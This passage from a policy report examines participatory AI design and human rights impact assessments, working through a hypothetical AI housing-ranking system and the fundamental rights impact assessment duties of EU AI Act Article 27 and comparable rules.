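- The "subfloor" serves one field, such as healthcare. It might consist of shared data, an adapted model, audits and rules, ideally under the control of non-profits, unions or local government.
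- The surface is a particular tool in a particular place, where the people affected can help to decide whether they want it at all.

One example is software that writes notes from the audio of medical appointments. A single clinic would struggle to check whether the software recognises speech in every accent. In the subfloor, patient organisations from several communities could pool recordings, use them to improve a shared speech model and name the risks that auditors should look for, such as those in Black maternal health. Each clinic's patients and staff could then build on that work when deciding whether to use the software, and patients could opt out.

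This would give affected people a question they can answer and spare each clinic from repeating the same tests. However, the case studies are hypothetical, and somebody would have to pay for the middle layer. An adapted model also inherits biases from the model underneath. In another of the examples, a union of journalists might have enough power to negotiate over the use of its members' articles, but patients in one city probably could not get a developer to retrain its model.

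### Participation-washing

Sloane and colleagues argue that with so little power on offer, participation can do harm by making a project look legitimate. They call this participation-washing and give precedents from other fields. Some cities, for example, require workshops before approving a building project, but planners can hold them and ignore what residents say. Sloane and colleagues contrast such consultation with "participation as justice", a long-term partnership that benefits both sides, but doubt that companies can achieve it. They also propose a searchable database of design failures, especially failures of participation, so that others can learn from them.

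Birhane and colleagues trace the problem further back, to British colonial rule in the 1920s, which worked through local chiefs and so appeared participatory. They quote Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder and wrote that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

Sincere participation can also be exploited. Birhane and colleagues worry that companies with more computing power could profit from the data that Masakhane's volunteers share, with little benefit to the languages' speakers. Māori organisers kept companies away from their recordings for this reason. Delgado and colleagues add that a token exercise can be worse than none if it takes the place of something better, which is a fair answer to the researcher who defended his two hours.

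Consultation can produce useful knowledge even when participants have no power, as it did in the housing study. Sloane and colleagues accept short-term consultation if the organisers design it for the specific setting and hear from the right people. It becomes participation-washing when organisers pretend that participants have influence. Delgado and colleagues therefore want each project to specify how much authority participants will have, which would make false claims easier to catch.

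But honesty alone does not give participants power, since a company could truthfully announce that they will decide nothing. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue that real control must include the possibility of refusing a system before anyone develops it. None of the 80 projects in the table offered that option.

### The case against more participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) makes the opposite objection, that it is a mistake to demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI. He argues that this demand does not answer a real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing forms of governance and uses resources in a way that leads to injustice. He also considers it morally short-sighted, because the public can overlook moral problems and create new ones, and the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it.

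Suppose a city with an elected council and an appeals tribunal adds a citizens' panel on benefits software. The panel may repeat the council's work. If it meets on weekday afternoons, it will mostly hear from people who are free then. And since most of its members have never claimed benefits, they might vote for harsher fraud checks. Himmelreich would prefer to make the administrative and executive side of government more democratic. Birhane and colleagues partly agree, holding that participatory exercises run by companies cannot replace democratic institutions, particularly where the state enforces the law by coercion.

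Maas and Moreno Inglés concentrate on the argument about legitimacy. In their summary, participation takes so many resources that it needs a special justification, such as coercion or pervasive effects on people's lives. Himmelreich thinks AI does not provide one, because it is coercive only in sectors that were already coercive, such as public administration and the courts. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI, which is itself a kind of coercion, and that the effects of a technology cannot be separated from those of the society around it. They concede that participation takes a lot of resources, and want representative groups to take part instead of everybody.

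Few people can opt out of AI, but that alone does not show that the public should help to design it. Few can opt out of banking either, and the same conclusion does not follow there. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

A narrower reply to Himmelreich uses his own test. The systems that matter most to marginalised groups are often in sectors he accepts are coercive, such as welfare, where an office can stop a person's income. He could answer that elections and courts already provide legitimacy there. But many refugees cannot vote, and many claimants cannot afford a lawyer, so these institutions protect them less than they protect other people. This supports giving such groups a say in particular public systems, but not public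 involvement in every decision about AI.

His claim that participation is the wrong response to injustice is harder to answer, because a workshop about software cannot raise benefits or hire caseworkers. The parents and caseworkers in the child welfare study seem to have thought so too, since much of what they asked for had nothing to do with software, but the researchers learned this by asking them.

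## How is a human rights impact assessment carried out?

Human rights assessors listen to affected people and work through a list of rights that states have already recognised. They should therefore check whether applicants can appeal against a decision, even if nobody mentions appeals. In a design workshop, by contrast, people talk about what matters to them, so the results depend on who comes.

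*Guidance on Human Rights Impact Assessment of Digital Activities* (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020) divides an assessment into five phases: planning and scoping, data collection, analysis of impacts, prevention and remedy, and reporting and evaluation. Assessors engage with affected people in every phase. Kernell and Veiberg wrote the guidance for the Danish Institute for Human Rights because earlier methods mostly dealt with projects with a clear physical footprint. It is mainly for companies, but its recommendations also apply to public bodies that buy or use digital systems.

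The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, describes its own method in the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). The method has four elements: an analysis of the system's context, engagement with stakeholders, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan for reducing them. Teams repeat the work as the system changes. HUDERIA is voluntary, and an organisation may use only parts of it. A committee adopted the method in November 2024, and in February 2026 ministers approved the first supporting materials, which cover the context analysis. The April 2026 edition lists the materials on stakeholder engagement and on dividing responsibilities as still to come.

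*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises researchers who apply for EU funding and the ethics experts who review their projects. It contains questionnaires for both groups and a worked case, but it is not official EU guidance.

All three methods could apply to a hypothetical city with 4,000 applicants for social housing. Caseworkers currently rank the applicants by need, and the city wants AI to do the ranking.

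### Scoping

The assessors first write down what the system does, which data it uses, who acts on the output and whom it could affect. Under HUDERIA, they also look for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. These can come from the setting, the design or the way an organisation deploys the system. In the housing office, they might include a history of discrimination in the city's lettings, old case notes based on poor translations and caseworkers with no time to question the system's rankings.

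Another risk factor is the number of people affected. The Council of Europe's examples include a chatbot at a local organisation with 60 employees, an employment agency with about 10,000 applicants a year, and an identity platform for more than 50 million people. The housing system is small by comparison, but its size does not reduce the harm to an applicant who loses a home because of a bad ranking.

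Assessors also work out who is responsible. Kernell and Veiberg's *Phase 3* (2020), the part of the Danish guidance that covers analysing impacts, distinguishes between causing an impact, contributing to it and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. If the city's own system produced a wrong ranking, the city would have caused the impact. A supplier that knew its software handled translated applications badly, and sold it without a warning, would have contributed. A company that only hosts the software might be directly linked, but it could become a contributor if it learned of the harm and did nothing. Kernell and Veiberg warn against letting arguments over these categories delay action.

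HUDERIA includes "zero questions" about whether to build or use the system at all. For example, the team considers whether an existing process would solve the problem better, whether the available data represents everyone well enough, and whether there are enough staff to manage the risks. The city might find that a simple points list is enough. If the team decides that the system is incompatible with human rights, the assessment ends there.

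The assessment can also end early if the team considers the impacts unlikely or insignificant. The team usually decides this before engaging with any affected people. If it has never thought about applicants who need interpreters, it could therefore clear the system without speaking to any of them. The Council of Europe partly guards against this by recommending a team with mixed expertise, but professionals from different fields can still overlook the same impacts.

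### Gathering evidence with affected people

Assessors draw on documents, test results, complaints and interviews. For example, a city could test an AI that ranks applicants by running it on all 4,000 applications while caseworkers rank the same people without seeing its output. The city would count applicants as misranked if the AI placed them well below where the caseworkers did.

| Applicants | Number | Misranked | Share |
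|---|---|---|---|
| Limited command of the language | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| All others | 3,700 | 148 | 4% |
| Total | 4,000 | 184 | 4.6% |

Applicants who don't know the language well are three times as likely to lose out. The real gap could be wider, because the caseworkers may have misread some of the same badly translated forms.

Interviews could explain the gap. For example, the form may ask who belongs to the "household", and many of the 300 may list only the people named on the lease, so that a family of seven in two rooms looks like a family of three.

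Kernell and Veiberg want assessors to consider people's perceptions without treating them as decisive. A social media user may believe that a platform is hiding his posts when they are just unpopular. Another may feel safe because a company promises to anonymise her data, even though flaws in the anonymisation could let others identify her.

Evidence is harder to find for a system that nobody has used yet. Kernell and Veiberg include a technique from BSR, a consultancy that carries out human rights assessments. A team picks a plausible future development, traces its direct effects and then the effects of those effects, and compares the results with a list of rights. For instance, driverless cars might lock in a wanted person until the police arrive, which would raise questions about arbitrary arrest. BSR presents the exercise as a supplement to an HRIA because it produces possibilities rather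 than findings.

The methods differ in how much say they give affected people. HUDERIA began as an Alan Turing Institute proposal, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), which called for project teams and stakeholders to judge the severity of impacts and design the mitigation plan together. Under the adopted version, a team can decide whether to run the engagement step at all, and takes affected people's input on mitigation "if and as appropriate". The Danish guidance is stricter because it requires assessors to establish severity in dialogue with affected people or organisations that represent them.

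HUDERIA advises teams on whom to include. They should consider people who face a disproportionate risk, people who are especially vulnerable to harm and people with little influence over the system. They should also reflect on what their own education, income and position might cause them to miss. In the housing office, a team of fluent speakers might notice that none of them has filled in a form in a second language.

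The most specific standard for engagement is the *Framework for Meaningful Engagement* (2023), from the European non-profit legal centre ECNL and the organisation SocietyInside. It has three elements: a shared purpose, a trustworthy process and visible impact. It gives priority to the people most at risk.

In the housing example, a shared purpose could mean that the city and the applicants agree beforehand to discuss whether AI should rank people, as well as how to word the letters. To trust the process, applicants would probably need independent interpreters and a guarantee that nothing they say will affect their place in the queue. Their impact would be visible if the city showed what it changed because of them, or explained why it changed nothing.

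ECNL wants developers and participants to feel that they have produced concrete results together, which goes beyond the consultation offered by most of the AI projects in the previous section. But people can be satisfied with a process that barely changed the system, so an assessor should also compare the system before and after the engagement. In 2023 ECNL was piloting the framework with the City of Amsterdam and a social media platform.

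### Scale, scope, remediability and likelihood

Once the assessors have listed the impacts, they rate each one by four criteria.

- **Scale** is how grave the impact is for the people who suffer it.
- **Scope** is how many people it reaches, including what share of a particular group. The Council of Europe also counts how long the impact lasts.
- **Remediability** is whether those people can return to a situation as good as the one they were in before. The Council of Europe calls it reversibility.
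- **Likelihood** is how probable the impact is.

Scale, scope and remediability together make up severity.

The scale of an impact depends partly on the person affected, as with a benefits claimant who has no savings. Kernell and Veiberg suggest three grades. The highest covers death and serious damage to health, the middle one covers the loss of basic necessities such as a livelihood, and the lowest covers everything else. A delay in getting a home would usually fall in the middle grade, but could reach the highest if the applicant has a lung disease and lives with mould.

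The guidance suggests thresholds for scope, measured against the whole population in an area and against any identifiable group within it. An impact gets the top grade if it reaches more than 20% of the population or more than half of a group. It gets the middle grade if it reaches more than 10% of the population, or between 10% and 50% of a group. The 184 misranked applicants are 4.6% of the total, which is below the 5% threshold for the lowest grade, but the 36 are 12% of their group, which puts the impact in the middle grade. In a more extreme example from the guidance, an impact reaches only 0.1% of a platform's users, but those users make up a quarter of a religious minority.

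The Council of Europe uses "exposure" to mean the share of a group that suffers an impact. In its example, people on low incomes may have high exposure to a system that allocates public benefits because they are the ones who claim them.

A harm's remediability depends on what the organisation can do as well as on the harm itself. If a city ranks someone too low on a housing list, it can correct the ranking in minutes, but it can't undo a winter the person has already spent in a hostel, and it may have no empty flat to offer. Kernell and Veiberg also ask whether the affected group accepts the proposed remedy.

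The Danish guidance and HUDERIA treat likelihood differently. Under the Danish guidance, a company deals with the most severe impacts first and considers likelihood if it cannot deal with all of them at once. HUDERIA combines severity and likelihood to set the level of risk. Both approaches can be reasonable, but a team that gives likelihood too much weight may neglect a rare disaster, especially before launch, when its estimates of likelihood are little more than guesses.

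Assessors should consider cumulative impacts, because a system that is tolerable on its own can be harmful in combination with others. If a city's housing and benefits software both misread translated forms, the same family may lose income and its place in the housing queue in the same month. Assessors who review each system separately could rate each impact as moderate and miss the combined harm.

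### Why numbers of people do not settle the matter

A severe impact on a few people can outrank a mild one on many because rights belong to individuals. If 4,000 applicants each have to spend ten extra minutes on a form, the total is nearly 670 hours, but no applicant has lost more than ten minutes. Adding up the minutes would hide the fact that a family that spends the winter in a hostel because of a ranking error has lost far more than any of these applicants.

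Kernell and Veiberg give the example of an algorithm that advises judges on whether a defendant is likely to flee or reoffend, in a country where defendants cannot appeal against its assessment. An accurate algorithm may harm few people, but in their example these are mainly indigenous people, and some of them spend years in prison that they cannot get back. Kernell and Veiberg suggest rating the impact as highly severe.

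If two impacts are equally grave and equally hard to put right, the one with the greater scope (the number of people affected) is worse. The Council of Europe suggests that any method of combining the criteria should account for both grave impacts on few people and milder impacts on many, but it does not say how to rank them against each other.

A gain in one right does not cancel a loss in another. Under the United Nations principles, a company may not offset the harm it does with good works elsewhere. Kernell and Veiberg give the example of a surveillance company that calls its product a net benefit because it reduces violent crime, although it also leads to wrongful arrests of people from ethnic minorities. Someone who is wrongly arrested still has a claim against those responsible, even if crime in the city has fallen. Kernell and Veiberg recommend recording benefits separately, because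 a report that mixes them with harms makes it easy to play down the harms.

HUDERIA's zero questions help a team judge whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks, which makes HUDERIA seem less strict. But it also includes a separate question about whether the system is incompatible with human rights.

Rights can also conflict, and somebody then has to decide how far to limit each one. Checking for fraud, for example, protects housing for those who need it but intrudes on applicants' privacy. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes settling such conflicts through proportionality, a legal test of whether an interference with a right goes further than its aim justifies. The city would have to explain why it needs bank statements from everybody, and could not justify this only by the number of frauds it catches.

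### Rating the housing system

The table below rates three rights on Mantelero's four levels, using invented rules to combine the ratings. The overall rating starts at the rating for scale. It goes up one level if the difficulty of remedy is high or very high, and down one level if the likelihood of impact is low or medium. Scope determines the order of rights with the same overall rating.

| Right | Scale | Scope | Difficulty of remedy | Likelihood | Overall |
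|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium (36 of 300) | High | Very high | Very high |
| Housing | High | Low (184 of 4,000) | Medium | Very high | High |
| Privacy | Low | Very high (all 4,000) | Low | Very high | Low |

Likelihood is very high for every right because the city's test has already found the errors and the system will read every file. Non-discrimination gets the worst rating because some people would wait months longer for a home on account of their language, which is often linked to their ethnic origin. The city would also notify them in a language they read poorly, so few would appeal in time. The impact on housing is easier to correct because most of the other misranked applicants can read the letter and ask for a correction. The impact on privacy is low, even though it reaches everyone, because the system reads only what caseworkers already read and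 nobody else sees the result.

Suppose a manager wants a single figure. If low counts as 1 and very high as 4, the average is (4 + 3 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2.7, which is below "high". The assessors could add freedom of expression and freedom of assembly, which the system barely affects, and rate both as low. The average would fall to (4 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 2, or "medium", although nothing had improved for the 36 people. A manager who saw only the average would have little reason to ask about them.

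### Prevention and remedy

HUDERIA lists four types of response in order of preference: avoid the impact, reduce it, restore people to their earlier situation, and compensate them. The city could avoid the discrimination by leaving the ranking to caseworkers, at least for the 300. If it wants to keep the AI, it could reduce the impact by having interpreters go through the form with each of the 300 before the ranking. It could also translate its letters and open a telephone line for appeals.

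Suppose it does all this and tests the system again. Now the AI misranks 15 of the 300, or 5%, and still misranks 148 of the others.

| Right | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Very high | Medium | The gap is now one percentage point, and appeals are easier |
| Housing | High | High | The AI still misranks 163 people |
| Privacy | Low | Medium | The 300 now discuss their health and families with interpreters |

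At a 4% error rate, the AI would have misranked 12 of the 300, so the remaining gap is three people and could be due to chance. The rating for non-discrimination falls two levels because the discrimination is now less likely and easier to put right. The scale of the harm is unchanged, since losing a home because of one's language would be just as serious.

Privacy has become worse, and the improvement in non-discrimination does not excuse this. The city should bind the interpreters to confidentiality and have them destroy their notes. Housing is now the most serious problem and needs its own measure, such as having a caseworker check everyone just below the cut-off for an offer. The average has fallen only from 2.7 to 2.3, which does not reflect the large improvement in non-discrimination or the new intrusion on privacy.

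If the city has already used the system, some applicants will already have been harmed. The city could restore their position by offering them the next suitable home, and compensate them for what they spent on temporary accommodation. When it cannot help everyone at once, it should prioritise people by the likelihood and severity of the harm they face. The Council of Europe notes that delay can make some harms harder to reverse. A family about to sleep in its car should therefore come before one waiting in a crowded flat.

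People also need enough information to seek a remedy themselves. The Council of Europe recommends giving them clear explanations that they can use in proceedings about a decision. For the housing office, that would mean telling applicants, in a language they understand, which facts lowered their rank.

After planning these measures, the team can return to the zero questions. Interpreters now have to interview 300 people and caseworkers have to check many of the rest, so the AI may no longer save much time. If it doesn't, the city could reasonably decide to drop it.

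### Reporting and review

The Council of Europe advises organisations to publish their findings and action plans, and to assign each measure to particular people or departments. A promise such as "The city will improve accessibility" would be hard to check, but if the report makes the head of lettings responsible for having the letters translated by March, tenants' groups can ask for them in April.

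Leslie and colleagues had also proposed an "assurance case", a structured argument in which the team states what it has achieved and supplies the evidence. The adopted version of HUDERIA leaves this out. Outsiders may therefore learn what an organisation plans to do without seeing evidence that the plan worked, unless the organisation publishes its test results.

Review continues until the organisation retires the system. A new assessment may be necessary if the software changes, if staff begin to use it for another purpose or if the affected population changes. For example, if refugees arrive in the city who speak a language that none of the interpreters know, the second test would provide little evidence of how the system treats them. Under HUDERIA, each organisation decides which changes should trigger a review, so a busy office could easily postpone it.

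*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, covers the assessment that Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires. The two organisations insist that an assessment must inform the decision to deploy a system, not merely justify it afterwards. One sign that an assessment is merely a justification is a report that appears after a city has signed the contract and recommends only changes that cost nothing.

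### The dispute over scores

Low, medium, high and very high form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without measuring the distance between them. Such scales make judgements easier to compare. The city can see that non-discrimination needs attention before privacy, and it can tell whether the interpreters helped. If two assessors rate the same impact differently, they can at least identify the criterion they disagree on.

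The averages above risk false precision because they assume that the step from low to medium is as large as the step from high to very high, and nothing in the evidence supports this. Numbering the four levels 1, 2, 4 and 8 would keep them in the same order, but the first average would become (8 + 4 + 1) ÷ 3 = 4.3, which is above "high" (4) instead of below it. Multiplying ratings causes a similar problem. On the original 1 to 4 scale, a very severe but unlikely impact scores 4 × 1 = 4, the same as a medium impact of medium likelihood, 2 × 2.

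Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, describe a disagreement about whether impacts on rights can be measured. Lawyers traditionally treat a right as either respected or violated, while risk managers ask how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Some business scholars believe anything can be quantified, but many human rights scholars are reluctant to put numbers on rights. Malgieri and Santos take a middle position, arguing that interferences with rights come in degrees and that assessors can and should measure them.

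They accept that expert judgement is necessary and object mainly to the vagueness of existing methods. If an assessor defines severity by "gravity" and gravity by "intensity", nobody can check the result. They note that Mantelero, in an earlier book, relies on experts who know the case law, and they complain that such experts have no detailed guidance on how to choose a level. They propose a catalogue of parameters covering effects on individuals, groups and society. In the housing example, one parameter might be the number of extra months an applicant waits. This would be easier to check than a rating of "high", but assessors would still have to decide how many months make an impact severe.

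Ferrigno and colleagues prefer legal argument to scores. They have assessors examine specific scenarios and reach conclusions that a stronger argument can later overturn. This method suits conflicts between rights and keeps the reasons visible. It would be slow for an office with dozens of systems to assess. They leave developing a formal model to future work.

Mantelero's 2026 note uses the four levels but does not convert them into numbers. As Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the note rates each right separately and does not average across rights. Mantelero also argues against making the exercise part of a data protection assessment, because in practice such assessments pay limited attention to other rights. A city that assessed only data protection could conclude that the housing system was nearly harmless, since privacy had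 the lowest rating of the three rights.

The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, published free software for such assessments in October 2026. According to Rijo's *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (2026), the user describes the system, selects the rights it may affect, gives each right four risk ratings and enters mitigation measures. The program then recalculates the remaining risk and exports a report. A working group of Catalan data protection officers, led by Mantelero, developed the underlying model. APDCAT reports that the group tested it on five real cases.

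The note and the tool both come from the same expert's work and rate each right separately on four levels, so they are more alike than the words "no scores" and "scoring" suggest. The tool adds a fixed procedure for combining the ratings. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, by the same network of officers, DPD en xarxa, shows how this works. It combines probability and exposure into a rating for likelihood, and gravity and the effort needed to reverse the harm into a rating for severity. These two ratings give the overall risk. The template counts exposure towards likelihood, whereas the Danish guidance counts scope towards severity, so assessors using the two methods could report different levels of severity even if they agreed on all the facts.

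A fixed procedure prevents an office from quietly changing the rules when it dislikes the result, but it cannot make the ratings more reliable. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. An official who has never met an applicant with limited command of the language might rate the difficulty of remedy as low because anyone can appeal by post, and the software would carry that error into its report.

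Organisations can also design their own scoring methods. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, by Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, combines a questionnaire with a matrix and tests them on a system called LoanLens. Seven of the ten contributors work for Intesa Sanpaolo, a bank. They know how banks use AI, but a bank that helps design the scale has an interest in how its own systems score, so outsiders should check the thresholds.

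The Turing Institute's proposal for HUDERIA included a "risk index number". The adopted version lets authorities or project teams choose whether to rate risk in numbers, words or a mixture. Each can use what suits its system, but "high risk" in one city may not mean the same as in the next. Kernell and Veiberg partly accept this, since they judge severity relative to the other impacts in the same assessment and reject any universal threshold. On that view, a city can use ratings to decide which of its problems to fix first, but not to show that its housing system is safer than another city's.

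## What does the law require of assessors?

The Danish guidance and HUDERIA are voluntary. From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require many public bodies in the EU, and some companies, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk AI system. This legal duty is narrower than the voluntary methods. Deployers must record whom a system may harm and how, but Article 27 does not require them to talk to those people or to drop the system if the assessment is unfavourable.

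### Who must assess

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the changes that the EU made in July 2026. Article 27 covers the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes decisions about benefits, jobs, policing and asylum. It exempts critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply. Two groups of deployers have to assess:

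- public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, for all the other uses on the list
- any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

The benefits office and the housing office from the earlier examples would have to carry out a FRIA. A private company that uses AI to reject job applicants would not, although the Act treats hiring as high-risk. The company would have to tell applicants that it uses the system, but Article 27 would not require it to assess beforehand how the system would affect refugees.

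The Act also lets a provider argue that a system on the list is not high-risk because it only does a narrow or preparatory task. If the argument holds, the duty to assess no longer applies. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, so it probably would not help a company selling software that ranks housing applicants.

### What the assessment must contain

Article 27 lists six elements. The right-hand column shows what the housing office might write.

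| Element | Housing example |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The AI ranks applicants by need, and caseworkers offer homes from the top of the list |
| How long and how often | Weekly, for three years |
| The people and groups it is likely to affect | 4,000 applicants, 300 of whom have a limited command of the language |
| The specific risks of harm to them | The AI ranks the 300 too low because of badly translated forms |
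| Human oversight | A caseworker checks everyone just below the cut-off |
| What happens if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | A named manager handles complaints, and misranked applicants get the next suitable home |

This page would be useful, but an office doing the minimum could fill in all six rows with much less. The list does not require the office to rate severity or compare the AI with a simpler alternative. The last element concerns what the deployer will do once harm has occurred, and only the row on human oversight clearly deals with preventing it. According to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*, the version that the European Parliament proposed in June 2023 would also have required detailed mitigation plans and a description of the specific risks to marginalised people. The final text refers only to "categories of natural persons and groups", so an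 assessor could write only "housing applicants".

The duty applies to the first use of a system. After that, the deployer must update the information if it considers that one of the six elements has changed, but the law sets no fixed date for a review. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or an existing assessment by the provider. This would save work for two cities that use the same software in the same way. But a provider would not know about poor translations in one city's old case notes, so its assessment could miss the problems they cause.

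The 2026 amendment also made it easier to reuse a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU data protection law requires before an organisation processes personal data in ways likely to pose a high risk. Deployers may now refer to parts of the DPIA in the FRIA, or copy them into it, so they don't have to describe the same database twice. But as Mantelero pointed out, DPIAs tend to pay limited attention to rights other than privacy, and a FRIA that reuses one could have the same gap.

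An office cannot test whether its software disadvantages an ethnic minority if it doesn't know who belongs to one, and data protection law restricts the collection of such information. The European Union's amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), could improve the evidence by easing this restriction. According to its recitals (explanatory notes), deployers may now process sensitive data, exceptionally and where strictly necessary, to detect and correct bias in systems such as a tool that scores applications for public permits. Article 27 still does not require deployers to test for bias.

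### Consultation, publication and the power to stop

The six elements do not include consultation. Recital 96 of the AI Act, which helps to interpret Article 27 but creates no duty of its own, says that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. A&O Shearman describes this as a recommendation, though "could" suggests something weaker. Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues (2025) note in *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* that the Act does not explicitly require stakeholder engagement, though they consider it essential.

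The Parliament's 2023 version was much stricter, with two requirements that negotiators later dropped. Deployers would have had to involve representatives of affected people as far as possible, and to refrain from using a system if they could not find a plan to mitigate its risks.

Workers have slightly stronger rights to information than benefits claimants. Under Article 26, an employer must inform workers' representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. The Norwegian metalworkers had won a comparable right by 1975. A benefits office only has to tell a claimant that she is subject to the system, and it doesn't have to inform anyone who represents her.

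The deployer must send the completed assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment or reply, so a city could start ranking applicants the day after sending the form. Authorities may exempt deployers from this notification in exceptional cases, such as threats to public security.

Article 27 does not require deployers to publish the assessment either. However, public authorities must register their high-risk systems in an EU database, and the Act as adopted in 2024 requires them to include a summary of the FRIA's findings. Tenants' groups could read the housing office's summary there. Entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section of the database and omit the summary. An asylum seeker therefore has less access to the findings than a housing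 applicant, although she may have more to lose. Banks and insurers do not have to register as deployers unless they are public bodies.

A bad FRIA result does not by itself stop deployment. But if a deployer has reason to consider that using a system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 obliges it to suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. An honest FRIA could supply that reason. This also gives deployers a motive to write a vague one, because a clearly described danger makes continued use harder to justify.

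The penalties are also uneven. The 2024 Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching certain duties, including deployers' duties under Article 26 but not the FRIA duties under Article 27. Each member state has to decide how to punish a missing FRIA and whether to allow fines on public bodies.

### The delay and the draft template

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed it by 16 months. In the recitals, the EU blames late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the Commission's slowness in issuing guidelines also helped to speed the amendment through, and that more than 110 EU businesses were among those lobbying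 for a two-year pause. There is a case for waiting until deployers know what to do, but public bodies can meanwhile introduce systems without a FRIA.

The rules were still unfinished in late 2026. The Commission's AI Office published a draft template only on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited deployers to express interest by 4 December in testing the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final template, and an online tool will help them fill it in.

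ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, had asked for meaningful public consultation on the template. The comment period partly meets this request, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the draft. However, the invitation to test the draft was for deployers, who can report that a question is confusing or takes too long to answer but are less likely than a claimant to notice that one is missing.

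The draft follows the structure of Article 27, which has no separate heading for consultation. A question about consultation could still go under the heading on affected groups, such as whom the deployer spoke to and what it changed as a result. This would not create a duty to consult, but a deployer that had spoken to nobody would have to tell its regulator.

### Rules outside the AI Act

Three other sets of rules are useful for comparison. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, an international treaty, opened for signature in September 2024. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required an algorithmic impact assessment since 2020. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies' "high-impact" AI.

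| Rules | Whom they bind | Must affected people be heard? | Can a bad result stop deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | No | Not by itself |
| Council of Europe convention | States that have ratified it, once it is in force | Only "where appropriate" | States must consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium |
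| Canadian directive | Federal departments | No, but consulting people earns points | The highest-impact systems need cabinet-level approval |
| US memorandum | Federal agencies | Agencies seek feedback where appropriate | Yes, if the system fails the minimum requirements and has no waiver |

The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. It covers public authorities and companies that act for them, and lets each state choose how to deal with other companies. States must have measures for assessing risks to human rights, and these should consider the views of people whose rights a system may affect. HUDERIA is one way to assess these risks.

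Canada's assessment is a scored questionnaire, and the department must publish the result. Some questions measure risk, and others give credit for precautions, including consultation with people outside the department. The risk score places the system at one of four levels, with stricter rules at higher levels on matters such as outside review and human decisions. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. A system that scores 54% would then drop from level III to level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. The reduction rewards good practice, but it also lets a department qualify for looser rules by completing paperwork, a kind of offsetting that human rights assessors try to avoid.

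The US memorandum requires an impact assessment, testing before deployment, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet these requirements, which is a clearer rule than anything in Article 27, but the agency's own chief AI officer can grant a waiver. The memorandum replaced one from 2024, and a later administration could replace it in the same way. Under the 2024 version, agencies were to consult affected communities, including "underserved" ones. The current version refers to end users and the public instead.

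### What happens in practice

Nobody can yet study how deployers comply with Article 27, but organisations in the EU have carried out compulsory DPIAs since 2018. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) draws on interviews from February to April 2025, in which 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries described how they conduct or oversee such assessments. The interviewees included lawyers, consultants and data protection officers, and 19 worked in Europe.

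Few of the interviewees' organisations followed an established method closely. Most adapted the assessment to their own procedures, and they rarely considered trade-offs between protection goals. The interviewees also thought DPIAs neglected the interests of data subjects, the people whose data an organisation processes. This matters for Article 27 because a deployer may now copy parts of its DPIA into the FRIA. If the housing office never asked applicants about their data, the copied text will not contain their views about housing either.

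The interviewees discussed building FRIAs on top of DPIAs and wanted more guidance from the authorities. Some saw potential in a single assessment covering everything, but interviewees also worried about "assessment fatigue". A tired officer with four similar forms to complete is likely to reuse old answers. The interviewees' views on FRIAs were mostly expectations, since the interviews took place long before the draft template appeared. The researchers recruited through their professional networks and referrals, so the sample probably leans towards people who take assessments seriously. That makes the interviewees' criticism of DPIAs more convincing, because they have the most reason to defend them.

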